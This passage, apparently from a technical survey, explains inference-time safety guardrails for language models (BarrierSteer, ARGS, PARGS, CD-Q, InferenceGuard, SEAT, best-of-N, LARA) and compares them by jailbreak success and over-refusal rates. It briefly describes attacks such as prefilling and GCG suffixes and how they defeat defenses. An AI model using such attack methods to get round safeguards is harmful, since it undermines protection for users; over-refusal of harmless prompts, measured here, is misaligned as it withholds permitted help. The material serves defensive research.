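A barrier function b assigns a number to each state h, positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must keep the rate of change of b at or above −αb, where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5, b may fall by at most 0.5 per unit of time when b = 1, may not fall when b = 0, and must rise by at least 0.1 per unit of time when b = −0.2. A system that starts inside the safe region cannot leave, because the maximum rate at which b may fall shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary.

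A language model's state jumps from token to token instead of moving smoothly. Tran and colleagues treat the difference between two successive activations, u0 = h_t − h_(t−1), as the move that the model proposes, and they look for the closest move that meets the barrier condition. For one token, with one barrier, BarrierSteer works like this:

1. The model computes the activation h_t at layer 20.
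2. The barrier network computes b(h_t). If the value is zero or higher, the model carries on undisturbed.
3. Otherwise BarrierSteer computes the barrier's gradient, ∇b.
4. It finds the move u that minimizes ‖u − u0‖² subject to ∇b·u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0.
5. It replaces h_t with h_(t−1) + u, and the remaining layers use the new activation to predict the next token.

Step 4 is a quadratic program, which means minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints. With one constraint, the answer fits on a line. Let c = ∇b·u0 + αb(h_t). If c is zero or more, the proposed move already complies. If c is negative, the solution is

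u = u0 − c∇b/‖∇b‖²

This adds just enough of the gradient direction to meet the condition and leaves everything else as it was.

In a two-dimensional example, the gradient is (1, 0), the model proposes the move (−0.3, 0.1), the barrier value after that move is −0.2, and α is 0.5. Then c = −0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.4, and the corrected move is (−0.3, 0.1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0.1). The move's second coordinate doesn't change because it has no effect on the barrier. The proposed move would have lowered the barrier value from 0.1 at the previous token to −0.2, while the corrected move raises it to 0.2.

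As long as the gradient is constant, a corrected activation has a barrier value equal to the previous token's value plus α times the size of the violation. In the earlier example, an α of 0.01 instead of 0.5 would have given 0.102. So even a tiny α cancels a step over the boundary, and a larger α mainly adds a margin. But cancelling the latest step doesn't help much if the previous activation was already far outside the safe region. If the barrier value starts at −1 and the proposed activation would move it to −0.9, the formula raises it to −0.55 when α is 0.5 and changes nothing when α is 0.01. BarrierSteer therefore relies on catching an answer as it turns harmful.

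### Learning and merging the barriers

Tran and colleagues trained four barriers per model, each a five-layer network. They took 320 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, attacked each model with nine methods, and collected about 2.75 million activations from its responses. As in SaP, every token gets the label of its response, so even a harmless opening word counts as unsafe if the answer later turns harmful. Training pushes all four barriers to be positive on safe activations and at least one to be negative on unsafe ones.

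With several barriers, the quadratic program has several constraints and no longer has such a simple solution. BarrierSteer therefore merges the barriers into one with a log-sum-exp formula:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k(h))

B is a smooth version of the minimum barrier value, and a larger κ brings it closer to the true minimum. For two barriers with values 0.5 and −0.2, B is −0.20 when κ is 100 and −0.60 when κ is 1. B never exceeds the lowest barrier, so if B is positive, every barrier is positive too. But B can be too strict, because it can fall below the lowest barrier by as much as ln(K)/κ for K barriers, or 0.014 with four barriers and κ at 100. BarrierSteer then applies the one-line formula to B. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP.

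### What the theorem proves

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected move satisfies the barrier condition for B. An activation inside the region where B is positive therefore stays there, and the violation of an activation outside it shrinks exponentially at a rate set by α. The result is local and assumes that B is smooth and that the difference between two activations describes the model's motion well over one step.

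The theorem mostly shows only that the formula solves the problem from which Tran and colleagues derived it. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that one correction brings an activation into the safe region, as the move from −1 to −0.55 shows. More importantly, the theorem applies to a learned boundary at layer 20, not to the output text. If the training data lacked some kind of harm, the barriers may have no boundary for it. An activation that every barrier rates as safe can also still lead to a harmful sentence, because the later layers and the choice of token come after the correction. Tran and colleagues rule out a worst-case guarantee for text, which would need a perfect classifier for every possible prompt and answer.

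BarrierSteer also loses part of the benefit of barrier functions because it acts only once some barrier is negative, whereas an engineer's controller would already slow the approach to the boundary. A barrier Lyapunov function does this with a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary, so the correction strengthens as the remaining margin shrinks. BarrierSteer also looks only one token ahead. Linear-quadratic control instead plans a series of corrections by minimizing the squared deviations from a target plus the squared size of the corrections. This requires a linear model of how the state evolves, which is a strong assumption for activations that depend on the token chosen at each step. Both methods would still depend on a learned notion of safety.

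### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 HarmBench behaviors held out from the barriers' training, using the same nine static attack methods as in training. The table's XSTest column gives the percentage of safe prompts that the model refused.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, SaP | ASR, BarrierSteer | XSTest refusals, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
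| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.22 → 73.65 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.22 → 62.55 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.92 → 20.94 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.94 → 12.95 |

This is a strong result against static attacks, with little downside except in Qwen2's arithmetic. Attacks designed around the defense succeed more often. The averages also hide some variation between training runs. On Ministral, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, averaged 6.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if four sets of barriers stopped every AutoDAN prompt and the fifth let through about a third of them.

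Tran and colleagues also ran a kind of control that TSA lacks. On Gemma, they used the learned barriers only as a trigger and applied a fixed correction whenever one fired. The attack success rate was 18.17% when the correction added a fixed vector and 12.50% when it removed a fixed direction from the activation, compared with zero for BarrierSteer's own correction. So detection alone doesn't explain the result, and the direction or size of the correction matters. But the fixed vector was a weak baseline. Adding it at every token lowered Gemma's rate only from 19.50% to 19.00%, whereas the refusal vector that Sheng and colleagues added to Llama 3.1-8B stopped every attack. A stronger vector with the same trigger might have come much closer to zero.

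### Turning up the strength

The strength α can be changed at any time without retraining. On Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues measured the following, all in percent:

| α | ASR | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.89 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.25 |

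The attack success rate hardly depends on α, which fits the arithmetic above, where even a very small α cancels the step over the boundary. But a large α makes the model much less useful. At α = 1.0, it refuses 76.9% of XSTest's safe prompts, and its MMLU score drops to 37.8 (random guessing would score about 25). The only reason to raise α above 0.01 on this model is to defend against adaptive attacks.

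The GSM8K score, by contrast, falls from 24.94 to 12.95 at BarrierSteer's default setting and is just as low at a tenth of that strength. SaP and the two fixed-direction methods also score between 12.4 and 13.2 on Qwen2. Because four such different methods lose nearly the same amount, the drop may come from something they share, such as the way the test software runs a model whose activations it edits. Running that software without changing any activations would show whether it is responsible. Until then, it is safer to assume that BarrierSteer halves a small model's score on arithmetic problems.

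The right α also differs between models. Tran and colleagues write that they used 0.01 for their main results, but in their full set of measurements, only Qwen2's figures match that value, while the other three models' figures match 0.1. The choice between these values makes little difference to static attacks on Gemma and Llama2. On Ministral, the average attack success rate falls from 8.57% at 0.01 to 0.83% at 0.1, but at 0.2 the model refuses 68% of safe prompts and its GSM8K score falls to about 10. This range is narrow, and developers need to test both safety and usefulness on every new model to find it.

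### Why SaP scores 3% in one paper and 24% in another

Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 3.25% for SaP on Ministral-8B, while Tran and colleagues measured 23.91%. The real gap is wider, because the lower figure includes an adaptive attack. SaP's average over the eight static attacks alone is about 1.7% in Chen and colleagues' paper. The unprotected model's rate on static attacks is around 50% in both papers, so differences in the attacks or the judging probably don't explain the gap.

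The main difference is how the two groups split their data. Chen and colleagues trained SaP on 80% of the prompts from the three most effective attacks on each model and tested it on the rest. The same harmful behavior, such as a request for a particular weapon, could appear in both sets with different wording. Tran and colleagues split by behavior, with 320 for training and 80 for testing, so SaP was tested only on behaviors it had not seen in training. They call this the stricter test, and it is closer to what a guardrail faces in use. But they also made the test easier for SaP by training it on all nine attack methods instead of three.

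The split can't be the whole explanation, because BarrierSteer reached 0.83% on the same 80 behaviors. Tran and colleagues credit its curved boundaries, but they also ran SaP with different settings. Chen and colleagues had tuned the weight on violations for each model and used 0.25 on Ministral, while Tran and colleagues used 2 throughout and scaled the distance term differently. Tran and colleagues found that changing this weight made no difference, but they tested this only on Gemma. The incoherent output may also matter, since a version of SaP that garbles fewer answers would also score worse on attacks. Running SaP with the original Ministral settings on the stricter split and counting incoherent answers would separate these explanations. Until then, 23.91% is the better estimate of how SaP handles new requests, though it may be somewhat too high for a well-tuned version.

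The two papers' results on curved boundaries also conflict. Chen and colleagues tried steering with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size as SaP. It classified Ministral's activations slightly better than the polytope, with 92.9% accuracy against 90.8%, but steered far worse. The GCG suffix attack still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 1.9% for SaP. Yet BarrierSteer's barriers are also neural classifiers, and they steer better than SaP. The difference may come from how each method uses the gradient. Gradient descent takes tiny steps where a classifier's output is nearly flat, and can run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. BarrierSteer's formula divides by the squared length of the gradient, so a flatter slope leads to a longer move. If this explanation is right, steering requires a classifier whose slope the optimizer can use, in addition to accuracy.

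### Combining 14 barriers

A developer may want to add a barrier for a new kind of harm without retraining the old ones. To see whether this works, Tran and colleagues separately trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category in the WildGuardMix dataset, and tested them on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the prompts. A single barrier reduced the rate to 4.74% on average, and merging all 14 by log-sum-exp reduced it to 0.86%.

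The single barriers work surprisingly well outside the categories they were trained on. The one trained only on copyright lowered the harmful rate across all 14 categories to 5.71%. Either harmful answers of every kind have similar activations at layer 20, or the corrections are strong enough to disrupt most answers they touch. The second possibility is a concern because the test ran at α = 1, and at that setting BarrierSteer's HarmBench barriers made the same model refuse three quarters of safe prompts.

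Merging the barriers adds to this concern. Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01 for this test, which with 14 barriers puts B about 264 below the average barrier value. Unless the barriers routinely produce values in the hundreds, B is deeply negative even when 13 of the 14 barriers are satisfied. As soon as one barrier is violated, the formula requires a move large enough to raise B by about 264 in a single step. Tran and colleagues attribute the benefit of a small κ to its taking more of the categories into account, but their measurements also fit the simpler explanation that a smaller κ moves the activations further. The harmful rate rises to 4.26% at κ = 1 and to 7.59% at κ = 50, which is worse than the average single barrier. On Gemma, with only four barriers and α at 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71 to 44.

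The same experiment provides better evidence for combining barriers. Solving the full quadratic program with all 14 constraints, which involves no such offset, gave a harmful rate of 1.82%. This is well below the rate for any single barrier, so the barriers do seem to complement one another. Tran and colleagues report no refusal rates or utility scores for any of the 14-barrier systems, so the 0.86% could mean that the 14 notions of harm combine well or that the model can no longer answer much once a barrier fires.

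## Steering the choice of each token

BarrierSteer edits an activation, and the model's remaining layers turn the result into token probabilities. A guardrail can instead change how the system picks a token from the probabilities. This requires only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and a way to score each token.

Most methods of this kind use a version of the same rule. For each candidate token v, they compute

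score(v) = log π(v | text so far) + w·r(text so far, v)

Here π is the probability the model gives v, r is a reward for the text with v added, and w is the weight on the reward. Higher rewards are better, so r is a safety score with its sign reversed. The system either takes the token with the highest score or samples in proportion to π·exp(w·r).

Suppose a user asks for help with fraud, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.1. The logarithms are −0.51 and −2.30. If the reward is −1 for "Sure" and +1 for "Sorry", a weight of 1 gives total scores of −1.51 and −1.30, so the model refuses. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are −1.01 and −1.80, and the model complies.

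The log π term acts as the penalty D in the general form, because it favors tokens the model was already likely to pick. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that the sampling version gives the best trade-off between the expected reward and the distance from the model's original probabilities. In practice, methods score only a short list of candidates to save time. If a jailbreak pushes "Sorry" off a list of ten candidates, the method can't choose it, however much weight the safety score gets.

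### Scoring an unfinished answer

The difficult part is r, because reward models normally rate finished answers and the rule needs a rating after every token. If somebody asks how to kill a process in Linux and the answer so far is "Using the kill", the next words could concern a command or a murder. A harmful answer can also open with the same polite phrases as a harmless one. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all use the rule above, but the score of a partial answer means something different in each.

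Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score each fragment of an answer with a reward model trained on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that the resulting score can be arbitrary. The training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two complete answers, so it places no constraint on fragments. A reward model could minimize its loss by giving every complete answer the right value, even if it output zero for every fragment. The system would then choose every token except the last as if it had no guardrail.

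This shows that fragment scores can be meaningless, not that they usually are. ARGS raised the average reward of a 7-billion-weight model on HH-RLHF by 19.56% over ordinary decoding, so its fragment scores must carry some information. (The same reward model guided the search and graded the answers, and the average fell again when w was too large.)

Rashid and colleagues' fix is called PARGS. They cut the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair to the same length, at many different lengths, and train the reward model to score the fragment of the preferred answer higher. With enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that an answer starting with one will be preferred to an answer starting with the other. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 1 means 73% for the higher-scoring fragment. The labels are as crude as those for SaP and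 BarrierSteer, because each fragment gets the label of its whole answer.

CD-Q, from Mudgal and colleagues, scores a fragment by the average reward of the finished answers that the base model would write from it. If 95% of the continuations of "Using the kill" earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the fragment's score is 0.95. Sampling those continuations at every token would take far too long, so a network learns to predict the average, much as RE-Control's value function does. Unlike RE-Control, CD-Q trains the network to match the average score over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of the score after the one token that came next. For example, if the next token is "command" with probability 0.9, leading to a score of 1, and "er" with probability 0.1, leading to a score of 0.5, the target score for the fragment is 0.95.

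CD-Q's definition seems the most useful for a guardrail because it directly predicts how the answer will turn out. The prediction is somewhat pessimistic, since it assumes that the unguided model will write the rest. The score is also tied to a particular base model. Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer still helped when they moved it to a different model without further training, but Rashid and colleagues argue that each new base model needs a new scorer.

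Rashid and colleagues compared several methods at summarizing Reddit posts with GPT2-large, an old, small model, and graded the results with a separate reward model. The average reward was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with PARGS. RLHF, which changes the model's weights, reached 2.41. Training on fragments, as PARGS does, therefore helped a lot on this task. It helped much less on HH-RLHF dialogues, where PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, each with a standard error of about 0.19. Best-of-N with ten samples reached 0.17 on those dialogues. Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS on both tasks, but they tested a variant called CD-FUDGE, which trains each fragment's score on the reward of the one answer that followed it. They did not test CD-Q, saying that the two variants had performed similarly in earlier tests.

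A guardrail can reduce the scorer's workload by scoring blocks of tokens instead of each token. In blockwise controlled decoding, the model writes several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats from there. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-N this way with up to ten times fewer samples.

### A safety budget instead of a weight

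These experiments measured general preferences and did not test resistance to harmful requests. A guardrail has to keep each answer safe while leaving it as helpful as possible, and a single score expresses both aims poorly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that most inference-time methods optimize only one.

The obvious fix is to subtract a safety cost, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, from the reward for helpfulness. But a fixed weight can miss the best answer. Suppose the safety cost may not exceed 1, and the model has three drafts:

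| Draft | Helpfulness | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A is the most helpful draft within the limit, but no value of λ selects it. Values below 2.5 select B, which breaks the limit, and values above 2.5 select C, which is barely useful.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, replace the weight with a budget. Their method, InferenceGuard, carries a number z along with the text, which records how much safety cost the answer may still incur. It starts at the full budget d, and after each token with safety cost c it becomes

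z ← (z − c)/γ

γ is a discount factor, and with no discounting (γ = 1) the formula is plain subtraction. Take a budget of 1 and three successive costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The remaining budget is 0.8, then 0.3, then −0.1, so InferenceGuard rejects that branch of the text at the third step. Costs are never negative, so the branch cannot earn its way back, and there is no need to see how it ends. In the theory a rejected branch gets an infinite penalty, and in the software it gets a very large one, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it.

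With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, however, the same three costs leave budgets of 0.89, 0.43 and 0.04, and the branch survives. Discounting makes later harm count for less, which is odd for a safety limit because jailbroken answers often put the dangerous details after a long introduction.

The budget would help ARGS little, because ARGS extends a single text one token at a time. Ji and colleagues point out that the budget has no effect on the choice of token until it runs out, and by then ARGS can't recover. InferenceGuard therefore uses a blockwise search with several branches. The model writes several short continuations, the system keeps the best few, and the model continues from each. When one branch runs out of budget, others may still have some left.

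InferenceGuard can rank unfinished branches with a critic, a small network that takes the model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. The critic predicts whether the finished answer will be within budget and how helpful it will be. If the first prediction is above 0.5, the branch's score is its predicted helpfulness. Otherwise, its score is the large penalty. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five complete answers per prompt from the base model. When a cost model can rate partial text directly, a simpler score is enough. If the search finds no safe continuation, InferenceGuard bans the tokens it has already tried at each position so that the next attempts differ.

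### What "almost surely safe" means

The theorem concerns a policy (a rule for choosing tokens) that minimizes the expected task cost, which is the negative of helpfulness, with the infinite penalty in place. If such a policy exists and its expected cost is finite, it stays within the safety budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. Any nonzero chance of breaking the budget, multiplied by the infinite penalty, would make the expected cost infinite. This property is stronger than keeping the average safety cost within budget, which a policy could do with a safety cost of 0 on half its answers and twice the budget on the other half.

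The theory also needs some technical assumptions:

- The safety costs are non-negative, so that the budget never refills.
- For any finite penalty, the task cost is bounded, measurable, non-negative and lower semicontinuous, which roughly means that it has no isolated upward jumps as the model's hidden state varies.
- Small changes in the hidden state lead to small changes in the distribution of the next one.
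- The hidden state contains everything needed to determine the costs and what comes next.

The proofs mostly show that an optimal policy exists in the space of hidden states and is still optimal for the actual text. Safety follows almost immediately once a finite-cost policy exists. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect optimizer would respect the budget whenever that is possible, but it doesn't provide a way to build one.

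InferenceGuard's measured safety rate can be below 100% because it optimizes imperfectly. Its search tries a limited number of continuations. If the model has only a 1% chance of writing a safe one, 16 independent attempts will all fail 85% of the time, leaving every branch with the same penalty and no safe response to return. The critic can also reject a branch that would have ended safely, or keep one that runs out of budget near the end.

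Ji and colleagues reported a safety rate of 91.04% on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which has. (These figures come from a 2025 preprint. A journal version followed in 2026, under the title *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.) The same theorem applies to both models, so the difference probably comes from how often each one generates a safe continuation for the search to select.

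An answer counts as "safe" here if its total cost is at most 10 under the cost model that defines the budget. A harmful answer that the cost model misses therefore counts as safe, both in the theorem and in the measurements. The test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for evaluating helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### SEAT: risk that can fade

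A running total can also use up its budget on a long but harmless answer. If a cost model gives each harmless token a cost of 0.01, an undiscounted budget of 10 runs out after 1,000 tokens. Judging each token by itself, however, leads to refusals too easily. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAT, which uses a moving average so that an isolated alarm fades but repeated ones build up.

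SEAT has the model write several answers to the same prompt in parallel, four by default. At each step, a reward model with about a billion weights reads each branch and outputs a safety score for every possible next token at once. ARGS, by comparison, has to score each candidate separately. SEAT converts the scores into safety probabilities s(v) between 0 and 1, and adds up the unsafe share of the likely next tokens:

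U = Σ p(v)·(1 − s(v))

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.7 and a safety of 0.1, it contributes 0.63 to U. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.1 and a safety of 0.98, it contributes only 0.002. U is therefore high when the model is likely to write something unsafe next, and an unsafe token with a very low probability adds little to it.

SEAT then smooths U along each branch:

R_t = ρR_(t−1) + (1 − ρ)U_t

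R starts at zero, and ρ sets how slowly the average forgets. With ρ = 0.8, here is what happens to one brief alarm and to a sustained one:

| Step | Risk of a brief alarm | Smoothed | Sustained risk | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The question about killing a Linux process resembles the first case. Tan and colleagues show an answer that begins "Using the kill", where only the third word looks unsafe. A guardrail that refuses whenever a single token's risk passes 0.5 would stop there. Under SEAT, the smoothed risk rises only to about 0.2, then falls because the next words are about a command and a process number. In an answer that explains how to kill someone, the token risk would stay high, and after ten steps at 0.9 the smoothed risk would be 0.80.

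Because of the smoothing, R takes four tokens to rise above 0.5 even when the risk stays at 0.9, so the first few tokens of a harmful answer can get through. A more serious problem is that some answers are dangerous because of one detail, such as a quantity in an otherwise ordinary recipe, and the moving average smooths out that detail just as it does the word "kill" in the Linux answer.

SEAT turns R into a safety value for each branch. This value combines an absolute part, exp(−aR), where a is a positive constant, with a relative part that compares the branch's risk with the average of all branches. With the absolute part alone and a = 2, the brief alarm ends at a safety of 0.70 and the sustained one at 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. SEAT refuses only when every branch is below the threshold at the same step. Otherwise, it returns the branch with the highest final safety.

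Tan and colleagues also prove that, at the same false alarm rate, smoothing gives a lower upper bound on the attack success rate than checking single tokens. Intuitively, an average of several noisy measurements is more reliable than a single one. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual rate is lower, so the experiments matter more.

### SEAT against SafeDecoding

Tan and colleagues compared SEAT with eight other defenses. The most relevant is SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that also intervenes while the model chooses its tokens. SCANS steers the model's activations, and Gradient Cuff detects jailbreaks by measuring how the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt is varied slightly. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested role-play. The researchers used Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, to judge whether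 each attack had succeeded. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from XSTest and the similar benchmark OR-Bench. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Defense | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | SEAT | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| | SafeDecoding | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 |
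| | Gradient Cuff | 6 | 42 | 100 | 34 | 37 | 55 |
| | SCANS | 52 | 68 | 74 | 70 | 6 | 46 |
| | SmoothLLM | 10 | 82 | 100 | 82 | 38 | 74 |
| Llama2-7B | SEAT | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| | SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| | Gradient Cuff | 2 | 16 | 52 | 36 | 70 | 100 |
| | SCANS | 28 | 34 | 42 | 26 | 18 | 60 |
| | SmoothLLM | 4 | 46 | 96 | 10 | 75 | 78 |

SafeDecoding blocks more attacks on Llama2, where an average of 1% succeed, compared with 4.5% for SEAT. On Vicuna both average 2%, though SafeDecoding does better against DeepInception and SEAT does better against GCG and PAIR. But SafeDecoding refuses most of the harmless prompts, including every one from OR-Bench. Tan and colleagues combine successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts into a balanced score, on which a system that refused everything would get 50%. SafeDecoding scores 59% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama2, compared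 with 96% and 89% for SEAT.

The four defenses not in the table do no better overall. A filter that blocks text with unusual perplexity stops every GCG attack, because GCG's suffixes are gibberish, but on Vicuna it lets through 88% of PAIR's attacks, which are fluent. On four other models with 7 or 13 billion weights, SEAT kept the success rates of GCG and DeepInception at or below 6% and refused 2% to 15% of the harmless prompts.

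Tan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks how to shoot a goal in football. SEAT's answer lists several kinds of shot. One of the two rival defenses in the example refuses on the grounds that shooting a goal could injure someone, and the other asks what "4o6l in foot" means. (The garbled words look like the work of SmoothLLM, which changes characters in the prompt.)

The low refusal rates are the most impressive part of these results and the hardest to explain. SEAT refuses 10% of XSTest's safe prompts on Llama2-7B, but Tran and colleagues found that Llama2-7B refused 41.6% of them with no defense. SEAT's branches come from the same model, and its reward model rates "Sorry" as a very safe token, so choosing the safest branch should, if anything, favor refusals. The gap could come from a different system prompt or from how refusals were counted, since Tan and colleagues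 detect them by matching keywords. Results for the unprotected models would have helped settle this, but their main comparison doesn't include them. SEAT probably does refuse far less than SafeDecoding, but I wouldn't expect a guardrail to cut a cautious model's refusals by about three quarters.

### Which parts of SEAT do the work

Tan and colleagues removed SEAT's components in turn on Vicuna, keeping the other settings the same. The clearest evidence for smoothing comes from comparing two versions without the relative part of the safety value. With smoothing, the system refused 41% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 65% of OR-Bench's. Without smoothing, it refused 93% and 85%, while attack success fell only slightly, from 2–10% to 0–4%.

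The relative part appears to matter even more, since restoring it brings refusals down from 41% and 65% to 3% and 9%. Tan and colleagues conclude that comparing branches is crucial for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A simpler explanation is that removing the relative part without adjusting the threshold makes the whole system stricter, because the relative part always raises the safest branch's value. At least one branch always has a risk at or below the average, and the formula gives that branch a relative safety of at least 1, which is the most the absolute part can reach. A fair test would retune the threshold after removing the relative part.

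In another version, Tan and colleagues removed the smoothing and the absolute part and switched off refusals, so SEAT could only return the safest of its branches. The four attacks then succeeded 64% to 82% of the time. On a model as weakly protected as Vicuna, all four branches are often harmful, so picking the safest doesn't help much. Most of SEAT's protection comes from deciding when to stop and refuse, so it is closer to a filter than its branching search suggests.

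## Choosing among or rewriting complete responses

The version of SEAT that could only return the safest of its four branches was essentially best-of-N with N = 4. Best-of-N needs only a model whose answers vary and a way to score them. The alternative is revision, in which the model criticizes its finished draft and writes a new one.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, but it only chooses among N responses that the model has written, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as before. This keeps the answers natural but limits what the search can achieve.

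Suppose that a fraction p of the model's answers to some prompt is safe. The chance that N independent answers are all unsafe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of having at least one safe answer to choose from is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and N = 8, this is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. A model that gives a safe answer less than a third of the time becomes fairly reliable, provided the score picks out the safe answer. But a good attack lowers p:

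| Safe fraction p | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

If each sampled answer is independently safe with probability p, a 95% chance of getting at least one safe answer takes about 3/p samples when p is small. An attack that makes safe answers ten times rarer therefore makes the search need ten times as many samples. The same relationship can be used to estimate p from an attack's success rate. Attacks on the selection-only version of SEAT succeeded 64% to 82% of the time, which implies that only 5% to 11% of the branches were safe, assuming that its scorer always found a safe branch when there was one and that p was the same for every prompt.

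p varies a lot between prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 harmful requests and no jailbreak. Manual inspection found that about 42% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. Averaging p over prompts can therefore be very misleading. If p is 0.9 for half the prompts and zero for the rest, the average is 0.45, and putting that into the formula with N = 8 gives 99%. The true figure is 50%, because drawing more samples doesn't help when p is zero.

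Results under prefilling attacks look more like this second case. In a prefilling attack, the attacker forces the answer to begin with a compliant phrase, such as the first step of a plan, and the model continues from there. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on Llama 3 8B with prompts from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded 89.7% of the time with no defense and 58.2% with best-of-N. With the same amount of compute, two more elaborate searches did worse than best-of-N, at 75.8% for beam search and 79.4% for Monte Carlo tree search, because they use much of that compute to score unfinished answers. Their own method, a beam search whose reward model scores every possible next token at once, lowered the success rate to 40.9%.

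A system can return a harmful response because it has no safe candidate or because it ranks a harmful candidate above a safe one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured these two failures separately. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts, discarded those that Llama Guard flagged, and returned the remaining answer with the highest reward. If nothing passed the filter, the system gave no answer. A second classifier, from HarmBench, evaluated the results.

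The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. Only 1.6% were harmful answers returned when no safe one had passed the filter, so the extra samples had the effect the formula predicts. The other 11.7% were harmful answers that passed the filter and outranked a safe one. When Wachi and colleagues ranked the same filtered answers with a different reward model, the total harmful share fell to 6.8%. As N grows, the harmful share depends less on a shortage of safe answers and more on the quality of the scoring.

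### LARA: choosing the weight on safety

Those systems apply a safety filter first and a reward afterwards. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, combines the two into one fixed-weight score, r − λc, where r is the reward for helpfulness and c is the safety cost. Take three candidate responses:

| Response | Helpfulness r | Cost c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
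|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **2.2** | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | **2.0** |

With no weight on safety, the system picks the most helpful response, which is also the most harmful. At a weight of 0.6, it picks a response that is half a point less helpful but much less harmful. At 2, it picks the safest response, which is barely useful. Developers usually set this weight by trial and error, but LARA calculates it from a limit τ on average harmfulness.

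The derivation starts from the problem of finding the best distribution of answers π:

maximize E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) subject to E[c] ≤ τ

E is an average over prompts and answers, and π0 is the original model's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π0, and β sets the penalty for that movement. The problem reduces to a search for a single number, which avoids an infeasible direct search over every possible distribution.

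1. Replace the limit with a price. For any λ ≥ 0, maximize E[r − λc] − β·KL(π‖π0) + λτ over all π, and call the maximum g(λ). A distribution that respects the limit has λ(τ − E[c]) ≥ 0, so g(λ) is never below the best value that the original problem allows.
2. For a fixed λ, the best distribution has a known form. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.
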